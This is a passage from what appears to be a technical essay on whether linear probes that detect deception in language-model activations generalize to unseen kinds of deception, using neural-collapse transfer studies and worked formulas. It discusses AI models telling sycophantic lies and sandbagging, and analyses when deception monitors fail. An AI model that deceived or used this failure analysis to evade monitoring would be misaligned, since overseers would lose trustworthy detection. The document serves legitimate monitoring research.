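At temperatures from 0.04 upwards, ImageNet accuracy is flat while accuracy at classifying car models falls by 19 points, so a difference in ImageNet accuracy cannot explain the drop. Temperature may still affect other properties of the activations, but this experiment makes tightness a much more likely cause than it seemed from the comparison of nine objectives alone.

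Kornblith and colleagues also tried chest X-rays, which are very different from ImageNet images. As in deception probing, each classifier makes a yes-or-no judgement and is scored by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). On 22,431 held-out images, softmax activations were significantly better than all the others for four of five conditions and tied for best on the fifth. For fluid around the lungs, the AUROC was 0.81 with softmax and 0.70 with squared error.

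The damage was mostly confined to the late layers. When Kornblith and colleagues retrained the whole network on each new dataset, average accuracy was between 85.1% and 86.4% for all nine objectives. The earlier layers, which differed little between objectives, evidently kept features useful for the new tasks. Deception probes that read a middle layer may therefore be less affected, though Kornblith and colleagues did not fit classifiers on middle layers.

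### Tighter clusters helped with the original classes

The result reverses when the new task uses the same classes as the original training. Kornblith and colleagues replaced each network's classifier with a new one for the same 1,000 ImageNet classes, fitted on 40,000 images from outside the training set. Softmax activations did worst, and activations with higher class separation did substantially better. They concluded that networks with tight clusters overfit to the training classes rather than to the individual training images.

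The pets dataset fits this explanation. It was the only one of the eight on which slightly tighter networks consistently beat the loosest. Of its 37 breeds of cat and dog, 25 are also ImageNet classes. An unmodified ImageNet classifier can identify 71.2% of the pets correctly if we translate its answers into breed names, but this works far less well on the other datasets. Moderate tightening raised accuracy on pets by up to about a percentage point, while squared error, the extreme case, lowered it by seven points.

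Research on learning from very few labels is less consistent. Kornblith and colleagues cite one study that improved accuracy with a penalty that increased class separation, and another that improved it with a change to the loss that reduced separation. They suggest that overlap between old and new classes may explain some of the reported benefits of tighter clusters, but they did not test this. They limit their conclusions to supervised classifiers of moderate size and expect larger sets of labels to reduce the trade-off.

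### Collapsing ten classes into two

With only two source classes, tightening can discard far more. Hui and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment in which a dataset has ten types of image, five of animals and five of objects. A network learns only to tell animals from objects and collapses completely, so every new animal image lands on one point and every new object image on another.

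Suppose someone then freezes the network and trains a new classifier on its activations to recover the original ten types. All five kinds of animal have the same activation, so the classifier must give them the same answer, which is right for at most one kind in five. The same holds for the objects, so accuracy cannot exceed 20%, however many labels the classifier gets.

This example depends on complete collapse for new images, which Hui and colleagues never observed. To see whether partial collapse does harm, they trained one network to tell odd from even handwritten digits and another to tell four kinds of animal from four kinds of vehicle, saving copies of each at different stages of training. They then used each copy as the starting point for a finer task, identifying each of the ten digits or eight types of image. In both cases, the copies with tighter clusters on the training data were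 less accurate on the finer task.

These experiments are weaker evidence than the temperature sweep. The tighter copies had also trained longer, so anything that changes with longer training could explain their disadvantage. Hui and colleagues retrained the whole network on the finer task because fitting only a linear classifier gave much worse results, so their results reflect both the quality of the saved activations and how easily the network can be changed. The final test set for the digits had only 100 images.

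The thought experiment has a more direct problem when applied to deception. If the two groups are honest and deceptive responses, the lost labels are the kinds of deception. A developer could no longer tell sandbagging from sycophantic lying, but a monitor that only has to flag deception doesn't need to. Similarly, in the thought experiment, all the animals still map to the animal point, so a frozen animal detector works perfectly.

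An unseen kind of deception is more like an animal that was missing from the training set. Hui and colleagues left deer and dogs out of their animal-versus-vehicle task, although the dataset contains both. The matching test would measure how often the frozen two-way classifier classifies deer as animals, and how that rate changes as the clusters tighten. The 20% ceiling is irrelevant to that test.

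### Noticing new classes and learning them

A network may also need to recognise that an image belongs to none of its classes. Tight clusters plausibly help, since familiar images then occupy small regions and leave more empty space for unfamiliar ones. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (Harun, Gallardo and Kanan, 2025) measured novelty detection and transfer to new classes at each layer of VGG17, an image network trained on 100 ImageNet classes. Layers with stronger collapse tended to be better at novelty detection (correlation 0.77) but worse at transfer (correlation −0.60).

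One set of activations seemed unable to serve both purposes, so they built a network in two parts. An encoder produces loosely clustered activations for learning new classes. A projector then compresses these into tight clusters for novelty detection and the original classification task.

To keep the encoder loose, Harun and colleagues added a penalty on activations that lie close together. For a batch of $N$ activations, each rescaled to length 1 and written $\bar z$, the penalty is

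$$L_{\text{spread}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log\, \min_{i \ne n} \lVert \bar z_n - \bar z_i \rVert.$$

The penalty grows without limit as an activation approaches its nearest neighbour, so the classes cannot shrink to points. The network also replaces batch normalization, which rescales activations using statistics from other images in the batch, with a method that treats each image separately. The projector has two layers whose weights stay fixed during training, arranged in the same widely spaced pattern that class means form under neural collapse.

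The table gives averages over eight unfamiliar datasets. Transfer error is the error of a new classifier fitted on each dataset's own classes. The last column is the share of unfamiliar images that are classified as familiar when the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar images. ViT-T is a small vision transformer.

| Network | Activations | Collapse measure (lower is tighter) | Transfer error | Unfamiliar images missed |
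|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | Ordinary network | 0.766 | 49.5% | 94.9% |
| VGG17 | Encoder | 2.175 | 41.9% | 87.6% |
| VGG17 | Projector | 0.393 | 66.4% | 65.1% |
| ResNet18 | Ordinary network | 1.11 | 49.4% | 97.4% |
| ResNet18 | Encoder | 1.762 | 47.7% | 86.2% |
| ResNet18 | Projector | 0.341 | 63.1% | 69.7% |
| ViT-T | Ordinary network | 2.467 | 52.7% | 90.2% |
| ViT-T | Encoder | 5.769 | 52.6% | 90.9% |
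| ViT-T | Projector | 2.748 | 63.5% | 83.2% |

In all three networks, the projector had tighter clusters than the encoder, and it was better at spotting unfamiliar images but worse for learning new classes. This supports the trade-off, but tightness does not explain every result. The ordinary VGG17 had much tighter clusters than the encoder but still missed more unfamiliar images. The ordinary ViT-T had slightly tighter clusters than the ViT-T projector but missed 90% of unfamiliar images, while the projector missed 83%.

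Removing batch normalization may also have caused the gain in transfer. When Harun and colleagues restored it in the VGG17 encoder and kept the rest of their method, transfer error rose from 41.9% to 52.0%, which is worse than the ordinary network. Clusters were tighter with batch normalization, but it can also do badly on unfamiliar data simply because the data have different statistics. ViT-T, whose design is closest to a language model's, gained almost nothing in transfer.

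The best novelty detector here missed 65% of unfamiliar images while falsely flagging 5% of familiar ones. A deception monitor with the same error rates would miss most new situations.

### Tight on the source or tight on the target

Much of the apparent conflict disappears once we distinguish how tightly classes cluster on the source data from how tightly they cluster on the target data. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Improving Transfer Learning of Deep Models via Neural Collapse*, measured both. They froze networks trained in various ways, fitted linear classifiers on new datasets, and compared accuracy with how tightly the new classes clustered before any retraining. Accuracy was higher when the new classes clustered more tightly. This pattern appeared across publicly available ImageNet networks, across layers of a single network, and in CLIP, a model trained to match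 images with captions.

This is partly true by construction, since classes that form tight, distant clusters are easy to classify. Li and colleagues argue that the measure provides information that a fitted classifier's accuracy on its training images does not. For CLIP, the tightness of the target classes was clearly related to accuracy on new images, while training accuracy was not. But the measure can mislead after retraining. When they retrained all of ResNet-50 on the pets dataset, the collapse measure on the training images fell from 1.49 to 0.12, but accuracy on new images dropped from 90.9% to 86.3%, apparently because the network overfitted the small dataset.

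Looser clusters on the source data went with better transfer, but only up to a point. In one set of networks the benefit ended at a collapse measure of about 1.0, while in another it continued beyond 2.0. There has to be a limit because spread within a class is useful only if it carries information. An untrained network with random weights, for example, has very loose clusters and transfers poorly.

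The two-dimensional example shows how source and target tightness can move in opposite directions. Honest and deceptive responses differed horizontally, while the topics, whales and chemistry, lay at +3 and −3 vertically. Suppose that training on the honesty label shrinks all vertical distances to a tenth. $V$ between honest and deceptive responses falls from 0.625 to 0.068, so the source clusters tighten, but $V$ between whale and chemistry responses rises from 0.14 to 13.9. Noise about as large as the remaining gap between topics would now make them hard to tell apart, and full collapse would erase the gap.

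Tightening clusters around the source labels thus removes variation that those labels do not need. This harms new tasks that depend on the removed variation, but it can help tasks that depend on the same variation as the source labels. It explains why, in the experiments of Kornblith and colleagues, classification got worse for car models and better for the original ImageNet classes.

It also fits the results of Galanti and colleagues. A network that separates 60 classes must keep more kinds of variation than one that separates five, so it is more likely to keep the features that distinguish a new class. Their new classes also came from the same datasets as the old ones, whereas Kornblith and colleagues tested transfer to different datasets.

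The more encouraging finding is hard to apply to deception in practice, because computing target tightness requires labelled examples of the target. A developer can measure how tightly honest responses and simple lies cluster, but cannot do the same for a kind of deception that nobody has collected examples of yet.

### Frozen classifiers on shifted images

Nearly all these experiments change the classes and fit a new classifier. A deployed deception probe instead keeps the same direction, and its label is supposed to mean the same thing for a new kind of lie as for the old ones. Poor transfer from ImageNet to classifying car models is therefore weak evidence that a deception probe with tight clusters would fail on new kinds of lies.

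Kornblith and colleagues ran a test that comes closer. They kept each network, its original classifier and the ImageNet classes, and changed only the images. The five test sets included newly collected photographs, sketches, artistic renditions and deliberately corrupted pictures. The eight alternative objectives, which all produce tighter clusters than softmax, almost always outperformed it.

The differences between objectives were small, compared with a spread of 45 points on car models. Accuracy ranged from 65.0% to 65.9% on the new photographs, about 12 points below accuracy on the usual ImageNet test images, and from 21.8% to 24.8% on sketches. Some of the alternatives' advantage over softmax may come from better accuracy on ImageNet itself, where they led by up to 0.9 points, but that lead seems too small to explain the gain on sketches.

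Robustness also did not keep rising with tightness. Logit normalization and cosine softmax were typically the most robust, although squared error produced far tighter clusters than either. So when the classes stay the same and the classifier stays frozen, moderate tightening seems to help a little, and the large penalty from the refitting experiments does not appear.

This test still differs from deception probing in two ways. First, the image networks were trained on the same labels they were later tested on, so their activations and classifier developed together, whereas a deception probe usually reads a model that wasn't trained to distinguish honest from deceptive responses. Second, a sketch of a dog clearly belongs in the class "dog", but a model that deliberately fails a chess puzzle may have little in common internally with one that lies about whales.

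## Why the probe's direction decides whether tighter clusters help

How well a frozen probe does on a new kind of deception depends on how its direction relates to the class means and spread of the new data. Under fairly mild assumptions, a short formula describes this relationship and implies that tighter clusters can improve the probe's ranking, make it worse or leave it unchanged.

### From a direction to an AUROC

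Let $w$ be the probe's direction, $\delta$ the mean deceptive activation minus the mean honest one on the target, and $\Sigma$ the target's within-class covariance matrix, averaged over the two classes. Because a score is a dot product with $w$, the average deceptive score exceeds the average honest score by $w \cdot \delta$. The scores of a class vary around their average, and the mean variance of the two classes is $w^{\top}\Sigma w$. Dividing the gap by the typical spread gives the signal-to-noise ratio:

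$$\mathrm{SNR}(w) = \frac{w \cdot \delta}{\sqrt{w^{\top} \Sigma w}}.$$

AUROC compares a random deceptive response with a random honest one. The difference between their scores has mean $w \cdot \delta$ and variance $2\,w^{\top}\Sigma w$, because the variances of independent quantities add. If the scores of each class follow a normal distribution, so does their difference, and it is positive with probability

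$$\mathrm{AUROC}(w) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{SNR}(w)}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. An SNR of 0 gives 0.5, an SNR of 1 gives 0.76 and an SNR of 2 gives 0.92. A negative SNR gives an AUROC below 0.5.

The formula needs only the scores along $w$ to be normal, a much weaker requirement than normal activations. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, argue that normal scores are plausible in high dimensions because each score is a sum over many coordinates. In their data from three language models, 73% of the skewness values were within 0.5 of zero, and 79% of the kurtosis values were within 1 of the value for a normal distribution. Most of the heavy tails came from a dataset of sycophantic lies.

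The assumption fails badly if only some responses carry information about the label. Hai and Li (2026) analyze this case in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, for probes that detect demographic information in text. If 30% of the examples in each class carry the signal and the rest scatter around the midpoint between the classes, the best possible AUROC is about 0.755, however tight the clusters are.

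### Tightness multiplies alignment

The direction with the highest SNR on the target is Fisher's, $w^{*} = \Sigma^{-1}\delta$. When features are uncorrelated, each feature's weight is its gap divided by its variance, so a feature gets a large weight if it differs a lot between the classes or varies little within them. The SNR along $w^{*}$ is $\sqrt{F}$, the square root of the Fisher distance. Hai and Li prove that if both classes are normal with the same covariance, no classifier, linear or nonlinear, can achieve a higher AUROC than $w^{*}$.

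Any other direction falls short by a factor that depends only on its angle to $w^{*}$. To see this, rescale the activations so that the within-class spread is the same in every direction. The gap between the means then has length $\sqrt{F}$, and the SNR is the part of that length that lies along the probe's direction:

$$\mathrm{SNR}(w) = \sqrt{F}\,\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and $w^{*}$ after rescaling. $\sqrt{F}$ measures how tight the target's clusters are, and $\cos\theta$ measures how well the probe's direction suits the target. If the angle stays the same, tightening moves the AUROC further from 0.5 in whichever direction it already lay.

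Results from real probes suggest how much the angle can matter. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026), a frozen probe had AUROCs of 0.874 and 0.706 on two insider-trading tests and 0.606 on sandbagging. Probes refitted on each target, using only 100 principal components of the activations, reached 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869. If the scores were normally distributed and the refitted probes were the best possible, $\cos\theta$ would be about 0.75, 0.33 and 0.24. The frozen probe could then match the refitted one on sandbagging only if the spread shrank to about a quarter of its original size.

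### A probe that learns deception and role-play style

An invented example with two features shows how a bad angle can arise. The first feature rises whenever the model deceives, and the second rises when it writes as if playing a part. In the source data, the deceptive responses are role-played lies and the honest ones are plain answers, so both features separate the classes. The gap between the class means is (1, 3). Within each class, the features are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1.

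With unit variances, Fisher's direction is the gap between the class means, so $w = (1, 3)$. On new source data, the probe has an SNR of $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$ and an AUROC of 0.987.

Now freeze the probe and apply it to a target where style doesn't differ between honest and deceptive responses, as when a model hides a fact in ordinary business prose. The gap is (1, 0), so

$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{1 \times 1 + 3 \times 0}{\sqrt{1^2 + 3^2}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{10}} = 0.316, \qquad \mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi(0.224) = 0.59.$$

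If every standard deviation halves in both the source and the target, the probe's direction stays the same and the SNR doubles. The table also includes two other targets. In one, style is reversed because the honest responses are harmless fiction and the lies are plain prose. In the other, the two features cancel exactly.

| Target gap (deception, style) | AUROC, frozen probe | AUROC, frozen probe, spread halved | AUROC, refitted probe, original spread |
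|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| (1, −1) | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.84 |
| (3, −1) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.99 |

Tightening the clusters helps on the target where the probe already ranks responses correctly, but makes the ranking worse where it is reversed. On the last target, the frozen probe stays at chance however tight the clusters become, even though the deception feature is three times as strong as in the source and a refitted probe is almost perfect.

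Even where tighter clusters help, they may improve a monitor's recall only slightly. If both classes have the same spread and the threshold gives a 1% false-positive rate on the target's own honest responses, recall is $\Phi(\mathrm{SNR} - 2.33)$. On the first target, halving the spread raises recall only from 2% to 5%.

The probe relies on style because style helps it classify the source data. Its AUROC there is 0.987 and would be 0.76 if it used only the deception feature, so this reliance isn't a training error. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses a general model of the same kind, in which some features have a stable relation to the label and others have a relation that changes between environments. The most accurate classifier in a given environment uses both kinds of feature. The paper also constructs a nonlinear predictor that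 is nearly identical on the training data to the best predictor using only stable features, but has almost zero accuracy when the unstable features' relation to the label reverses.

Such a probe may also be confident when it is wrong. In *Active Learning of Robust Models*, Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on two features that nearly always agreed, although only one determined the label. The other feature tilted the classifier's boundary, leaving large regions far from it where the classifier was wrong. Checking only the responses with borderline probe scores would miss errors like these.

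More varied source data can remove the tilt. In the two-feature example, suppose half the source lies have a gap of (1, 3) and the other half a gap of (1, −3). The style differences average out, the probe's direction becomes (1, 0), and its AUROC is 0.76 on both the (1, 0) and the (1, −1) targets. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, did something similar with true and false statements about cities. Closely associated words such as "Beijing" and "China" tend to appear together in plain statements that are true and in negated statements that are false. Probes trained on both kinds of statement generalized better than those trained on plain statements alone.

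Doing this for every unstable feature may take many kinds of training data. Rosenfeld and colleagues study invariant risk minimization, a training method designed to find stable features. In their linear model with unlimited data, it is guaranteed to find them only when there are more training environments than unstable dimensions. Nobody knows how many unstable dimensions an activation has, so the dozen or so available kinds of deception may be too few.

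### Tightening only the source

The examples so far shrink the source and target clusters together. A more uniform training set tightens only the source clusters, which can change the probe's direction. In the next table, one source feature at a time has its variance cut from 1 to 0.25, while the target variances stay at 1. $V$ is the class-distance normalized variance, which is lower for tighter clusters.

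| Source variances (deception, style) | Source $V$ | Source AUROC | Probe direction | AUROC on (1, 0) | AUROC on (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.200 | 0.987 | (1, 3) | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| 1, 0.25 | 0.125 | above 0.9999 | (1, 12) | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| 0.25, 1 | 0.125 | 0.995 | (4, 3) | 0.71 | 0.56 |

When style varies less, it predicts the source labels more reliably, so the probe's weight on it rises from 3 to 3/0.25 = 12. On the first target, the SNR falls to $1/\sqrt{145}$, or 0.083, and the AUROC falls to 0.52. Cutting the variance of the deception feature instead gives the direction (4, 3), with an SNR of 4/5 and an AUROC of 0.71 on the same target. It also corrects the reversed ranking on the second target.

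Both changes tighten the source clusters by exactly the same amount, as measured by $V$, but they have opposite effects on the targets. The Fisher distance differs between the two, but it is larger for the source whose probe transfers worse (37 against 13). Source AUROC doesn't predict the effect on the targets either, since it rises in both cases and is close to its maximum. Hai and Li point out that it exceeds 0.997 for any SNR of 4 or more.

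Instruction pairs could plausibly produce the harmful version. Their wording hardly varies, so any feature that tracks it will have little variance within each class and receive a large weight.

How far this happens depends on how the researcher fits the probe. A difference-of-means probe doesn't take variance into account, so its direction stays at (1, 3) and its AUROC on the first target stays at 0.59 in all three rows. Marks and Tegmark apply the $\Sigma^{-1}$ correction when they test a difference-of-means probe on its own dataset, but not when they test it on a different one.

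Logistic regression responds to variance, and with unlimited data and normally distributed classes of equal covariance, it finds the same direction as Fisher's method. A penalty on large weights reduces the effect of variance on the direction. The nearest equivalent in Fisher's method is to add a constant to every variance. Adding 1 when the style variance is 0.25 gives a direction of about (1, 4.8) and an AUROC of 0.56. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) also finds that a linear model's reliance on a misleading feature depends on the strength of the penalty and the covariance of the data. If the training examples are perfectly separable and the penalty is negligible, logistic regression approaches the direction with the widest margin, so Fisher's formula is only an approximation for many real probes.

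Different fitting methods can produce probes with very different directions that separate the source data about equally well. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) examined how models handle conflicting instructions and fitted three probes to the same activations, using difference of means, its covariance-corrected version and logistic regression. All three separated the classes cleanly. The average cosine between their directions, ignoring sign, ranged from 0.02 to 0.30 depending on the pair, where 1 means parallel and 0 means perpendicular.

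### Mahalanobis cosine similarity

Two probes can behave similarly even when the cosine between their directions is low. Suppose the directions are (1, 5) and (1, −5), and the target data have a variance of 1 along the first coordinate but only 0.0001 along the second. The plain cosine is −0.92, so the directions are nearly opposite. But the second coordinate hardly varies across responses, so the two probes rank the responses in almost the same order.

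Language-model activations have many such coordinates. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, estimate that their activations, with 8,192 dimensions, vary appreciably along only one or two hundred. They therefore compare probes with the Mahalanobis cosine similarity (MCS), which weights each dimension by how much the target data vary along it:

$$\mathrm{MCS}(w, w^{*}) = \frac{w^{\top} \Sigma_{\text{tot}}\, w^{*}}{\sqrt{w^{\top} \Sigma_{\text{tot}}\, w}\;\sqrt{w^{*\top} \Sigma_{\text{tot}}\, w^{*}}}.$$

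Here $w$ is the frozen probe, $w^{*}$ is a reference probe fitted on the target, and $\Sigma_{\text{tot}}$ is the covariance of all target activations, honest and deceptive together. In the example with directions (1, 5) and (1, −5), MCS is 0.995.

MCS is the ordinary correlation between the scores that the frozen probe and the reference probe give to the same target responses. The numerator is the covariance between the two probes' scores, and the denominator is the product of their standard deviations.

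Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte derive a closed form for it. With equal numbers of honest and deceptive responses, each class mean lies half the gap from the overall mean, so $\Sigma_{\text{tot}} = \Sigma + \tfrac{1}{4}\delta\delta^{\top}$. Write $s$ for the frozen probe's SNR on the target and $v$ for $w^{\top}\Sigma w$, so that $w \cdot \delta = s\sqrt{v}$. If the reference probe is Fisher's direction, then $\Sigma w^{*} = \delta$ and $\delta \cdot w^{*} = F$. The three parts of the fraction become

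$$w^{\top}\Sigma_{\text{tot}}w^{*} = s\sqrt{v}\left(1 + \tfrac{F}{4}\right), \quad w^{\top}\Sigma_{\text{tot}}w = v\left(1 + \tfrac{s^2}{4}\right), \quad w^{*\top}\Sigma_{\text{tot}}w^{*} = F\left(1 + \tfrac{F}{4}\right),$$

and substituting them gives

$$\mathrm{MCS} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{F}}\sqrt{\frac{1 + F/4}{1 + s^2/4}}.$$

As $F$ grows, this approaches $s/\sqrt{4 + s^2}$, which depends only on the frozen probe's SNR. AUROC also depends only on the SNR, so each determines the other. Both are S-shaped functions of the SNR that flatten at similar rates, so plotting AUROC against this limit gives nearly a straight line, with a slope of $1/\sqrt{\pi}$ (about 0.564) at the centre.

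| SNR on the target | MCS (large $F$) | AUROC | Straight line, 0.5 + 0.564 × MCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.45 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.998 | 1.005 |

The line breaks down near the top, where it predicts an AUROC above 1.

### How closely the measure tracks transfer

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues found this relationship empirically before anyone had proved it. They trained probes for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on datasets of various kinds of true and false statements and lies, then tested each probe on the other datasets. A linear fit on MCS explained 98% of the variation in AUROC ($R^2 = 0.98$), compared with 56% for plain cosine. In simulations with five differently shaped distributions, $R^2$ was at least 0.957 for MCS and between 0.012 and 0.553 for plain cosine.

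Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte extended the test to 24 datasets: ten on truthfulness or deception, six on the gender of a writer or of a person in the text, and eight on general language tasks. They split each target dataset in half, fitted the reference probe and the covariance on one half, and measured the frozen probe's AUROC on the other.

| Model | Task | $R^2$, MCS | $R^2$, plain cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
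| Llama-3.3-70B | Truthfulness and deception | 0.980 | 0.441 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Gender | 0.976 | 0.723 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | General language tasks | 0.936 | 0.057 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Truthfulness and deception | 0.935 | 0.530 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Truthfulness and deception | 0.994 | 0.656 |

At three other layers of the largest model, $R^2$ for MCS was between 0.963 and 0.990.

These figures are not very surprising. When a reference probe separates the target almost perfectly, its scores are close to the labels, so MCS is close to the correlation between the frozen probe's scores and the true labels. That correlation already measures how well the frozen probe performs. The study shows that performance on one half of a target dataset, measured this way, closely matches AUROC on the other half, but it does not show that anyone can predict transfer from the source.

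The proof also identifies four conditions under which the straight line fails, and Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte tested each of them.

- **Within-class covariance.** If $\Sigma$ replaces $\Sigma_{\text{tot}}$, MCS becomes $s/\sqrt{F}$, the $\cos\theta$ from before. It no longer flattens as the SNR rises, so AUROC traces an S-shaped curve against it. On the main data, $R^2$ fell from 0.98 to 0.83.
- **A reference probe far from Fisher's direction.** The proof relies on $\Sigma w^{*} = \delta$, which generally fails for a difference of means. Using one as the reference lowered $R^2$ to 0.79. The frozen probe can have any direction.
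- **Loose target clusters.** When $F$ is small, the slope depends on it. The central slope is about 0.25 at $\sqrt{F} = 1$ and 0.40 at $\sqrt{F} = 2$. In simulated data with $\sqrt{F}$ between 0.1 and 2, each target had its own line, and a single line through all of them had an $R^2$ of 0.666.
- **Unequal classes.** If a share $\pi$ of the responses is deceptive, $\pi(1 - \pi)$ replaces the 1/4 in the formula. For a probe with an SNR of 2 on a very tight target, MCS falls from 0.71 to 0.20 when only 1% of responses are deceptive, while AUROC stays at 0.92. In simulations that mixed balanced and unbalanced data, $R^2$ was 0.84.

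The last condition matters for monitoring because lies are probably rare among a deployed model's responses. A developer would have to correct for the frequency of lies or compute MCS on a balanced sample.

In the language-model data, $\sqrt{F}$ ranged from 22 to more than 2,700, values that suggest tight clusters but almost certainly overstate how tight they are. Even at 22, a probe would essentially never rank a pair of new responses wrongly. But the lowest AUROC that Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte report for probes tested on the kind of data they were trained on is 0.95, which corresponds to an SNR of only 2.3.

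This is probably because they estimated $F$ on the same half of the data they used to fit the reference probe. The role-play dataset has 371 responses, so each half contains about 185 points in thousands of dimensions, and some direction will separate such a small set perfectly by chance. Hai and Li measured how much this inflates the estimate, using simulated data in 768 dimensions. With 300 examples and no true difference between the classes, the usual estimate of $\sqrt{F}$ was 3.24. Cross-fitting, which estimates the gap separately on two halves of the data, reduced it to 0.50.

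The inflation doesn't weaken, and may improve, the match between MCS and AUROC. A reference probe that has memorized its half of the data reproduces the labels there, which brings MCS closer to the correlation with the labels. But the reported values of $F$ don't reliably indicate how tightly honest and deceptive responses would cluster on new data.

### What unlabelled activations cannot reveal

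Like target tightness, MCS requires labelled examples of the target. MCS needs them to fit the reference probe, so a developer cannot use it to certify that the frozen probe will detect an unknown kind of deception. A developer who has labelled examples can measure the frozen probe's AUROC directly, then use MCS to help explain why the probe transferred well or badly.

Unlabelled data from the target would not solve this in general. For the two-feature target with a gap of (1, −1), the frozen probe has an AUROC of 0.33. Swapping the honest and deceptive labels without changing any activations raises the AUROC to 0.67. Every measurement of the activations alone, including their overall covariance and how clearly they form two clusters, is the same in both cases.

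Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Even someone who knows the labelled source distribution and the unlabelled target distribution completely cannot determine a classifier's accuracy on the target without assuming something about how the two differ. That assumption must be strong enough to determine how the labels depend on the inputs in the target.

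Some assumptions of this kind work well in practice. Garg and colleagues choose a confidence threshold so that the share of source examples below it equals the source error rate, then estimate the target error as the share of target examples below the same threshold. On a range of shifted image and text datasets, their estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. But the method relies on confidence staying linked to correctness. On the (1, −1) target, tightening the clusters breaks that link further, because the probe's scores move away from the boundary even as more of its rankings become wrong.

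Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte suggest finding the reference direction with an unsupervised method, which would remove the need for labels. Such a method could find two clusters in a new kind of data, but researchers would still need some reason to call one of them deceptive.

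## Whether deception is one class or several

Whether a frozen probe's direction works for a new kind of deception depends on how language models represent deception. There are three main hypotheses about how they do.

### Three hypotheses and their predictions

One hypothesis is that every kind of deception shares a single direction in a model's representations. A probe that learns this direction from one kind would then detect all the others. Another is that each kind has its own direction, so training a probe on known kinds would not help it detect a new one. Ying and colleagues propose an intermediate view in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*: some directions are shared by every kind, some are specific to one, and many are shared by a few. A probe should then transfer well between some kinds and badly between others.

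A simple model turns these hypotheses into numbers. Suppose the gap between the mean deceptive and mean honest activations for kind $i$ is

$$\delta_i = a\,g + b\,u_i,$$

where $g$ is a direction that all kinds share and $u_i$ is private to kind $i$. These directions are perpendicular and have length 1, and the within-class spread is 1 in every direction. The cosine between the gaps of any two kinds is then $\rho = a^2/(a^2+b^2)$, and the best possible signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) on each kind is $S = \sqrt{a^2+b^2}$.

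A difference-of-means probe trained on one kind of deception has an SNR of $\rho S$ on any other. A probe trained on $K$ kinds averages their gaps, which keeps the shared part and shrinks the private ones. Its SNR on a new kind is $a^2/\sqrt{a^2+b^2/K}$. The table gives the resulting AUROCs for $S = 3$.

| Cosine between kinds | Trained on one kind, tested on another | Trained on four kinds, tested on the same four | Trained on four kinds, tested on a fifth |
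|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (one shared direction) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 (partly shared) | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| 0 (separate directions) | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.50 |

Under the spectrum hypothesis, the cosine varies from pair to pair, so a real set of results would mix all three rows.

The bottom row shows that one probe can detect four kinds of deception fairly well even if they have nothing in common, because the probe's direction can be the sum of four unrelated directions. Only the last column shows whether a broadly trained probe detects an unseen kind.

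### Where probes transfer and where they fail

To test their hypothesis, Ying and colleagues collected true and false statements of five types for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. They also built two datasets of lies.

The sycophantic lies come from science and mathematics questions. Ying and colleagues first asked each question without context to measure the model's belief. They then asked it again with an invented biography of an expert user who favours a particular answer. A response counts as a lie if the model changes its earlier answer to agree with the user, which happened 8.5% of the time. Each lie is paired with an honest response to the same question and biography, so a probe can't identify the lie from either of them.

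In the other dataset, which Ying and colleagues call expectation-inverted, the user asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. The user now expects falsehoods, so the researchers label true statements as lies and false ones as honest.

| Training data | Test data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Any one dataset | New examples from the same dataset | above 0.95 |
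| Definitional statements | Empirical statements | 0.99 |
| Sycophantic lies | Definitional statements | 0.60 |
| One of the five statement types | Sycophantic or expectation-inverted lies | about 0.55 |
| Expectation-inverted lies | The five statement types | about 0.28 |

Probes transfer almost perfectly among the statement types and selectively to insider trading, sandbagging and role-played lying, but barely detect sycophantic lies. Neither extreme hypothesis fits this pattern. Differences in the probes' directions, weighted by how the target data vary, account for nearly all of it, as the previous section described.

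The labels partly explain the reversed result. The "lies" in the expectation-inverted data are true statements, so a probe that learned to detect literal truth from this data would rank ordinary true statements as lies. But the other probes perform near chance on the expectation-inverted data, and if they detected only literal truth, they would reverse just as strongly. The request for dishonesty seems to change how the model represents the statements as well as how they are labeled.

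Labelling cannot explain the failure on sycophantic lies in the same way. Ying and colleagues trace part of it to post-training, the stage that turns a model trained on raw text into a chat assistant. In the base versions of the 70-billion and 8-billion-parameter Llama models, probes trained on the statement types other than ethical had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies. In the chat versions, this fell to 0.62 and 0.59. Two Qwen models showed a similar change only when the probes had a much stronger penalty on large weights, so the size of the effect depends on how researchers fit the probe. If post-training does make a model represent kinds of deception more differently, a probe that works on one version of the model may not work on the next.

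### Training on every kind

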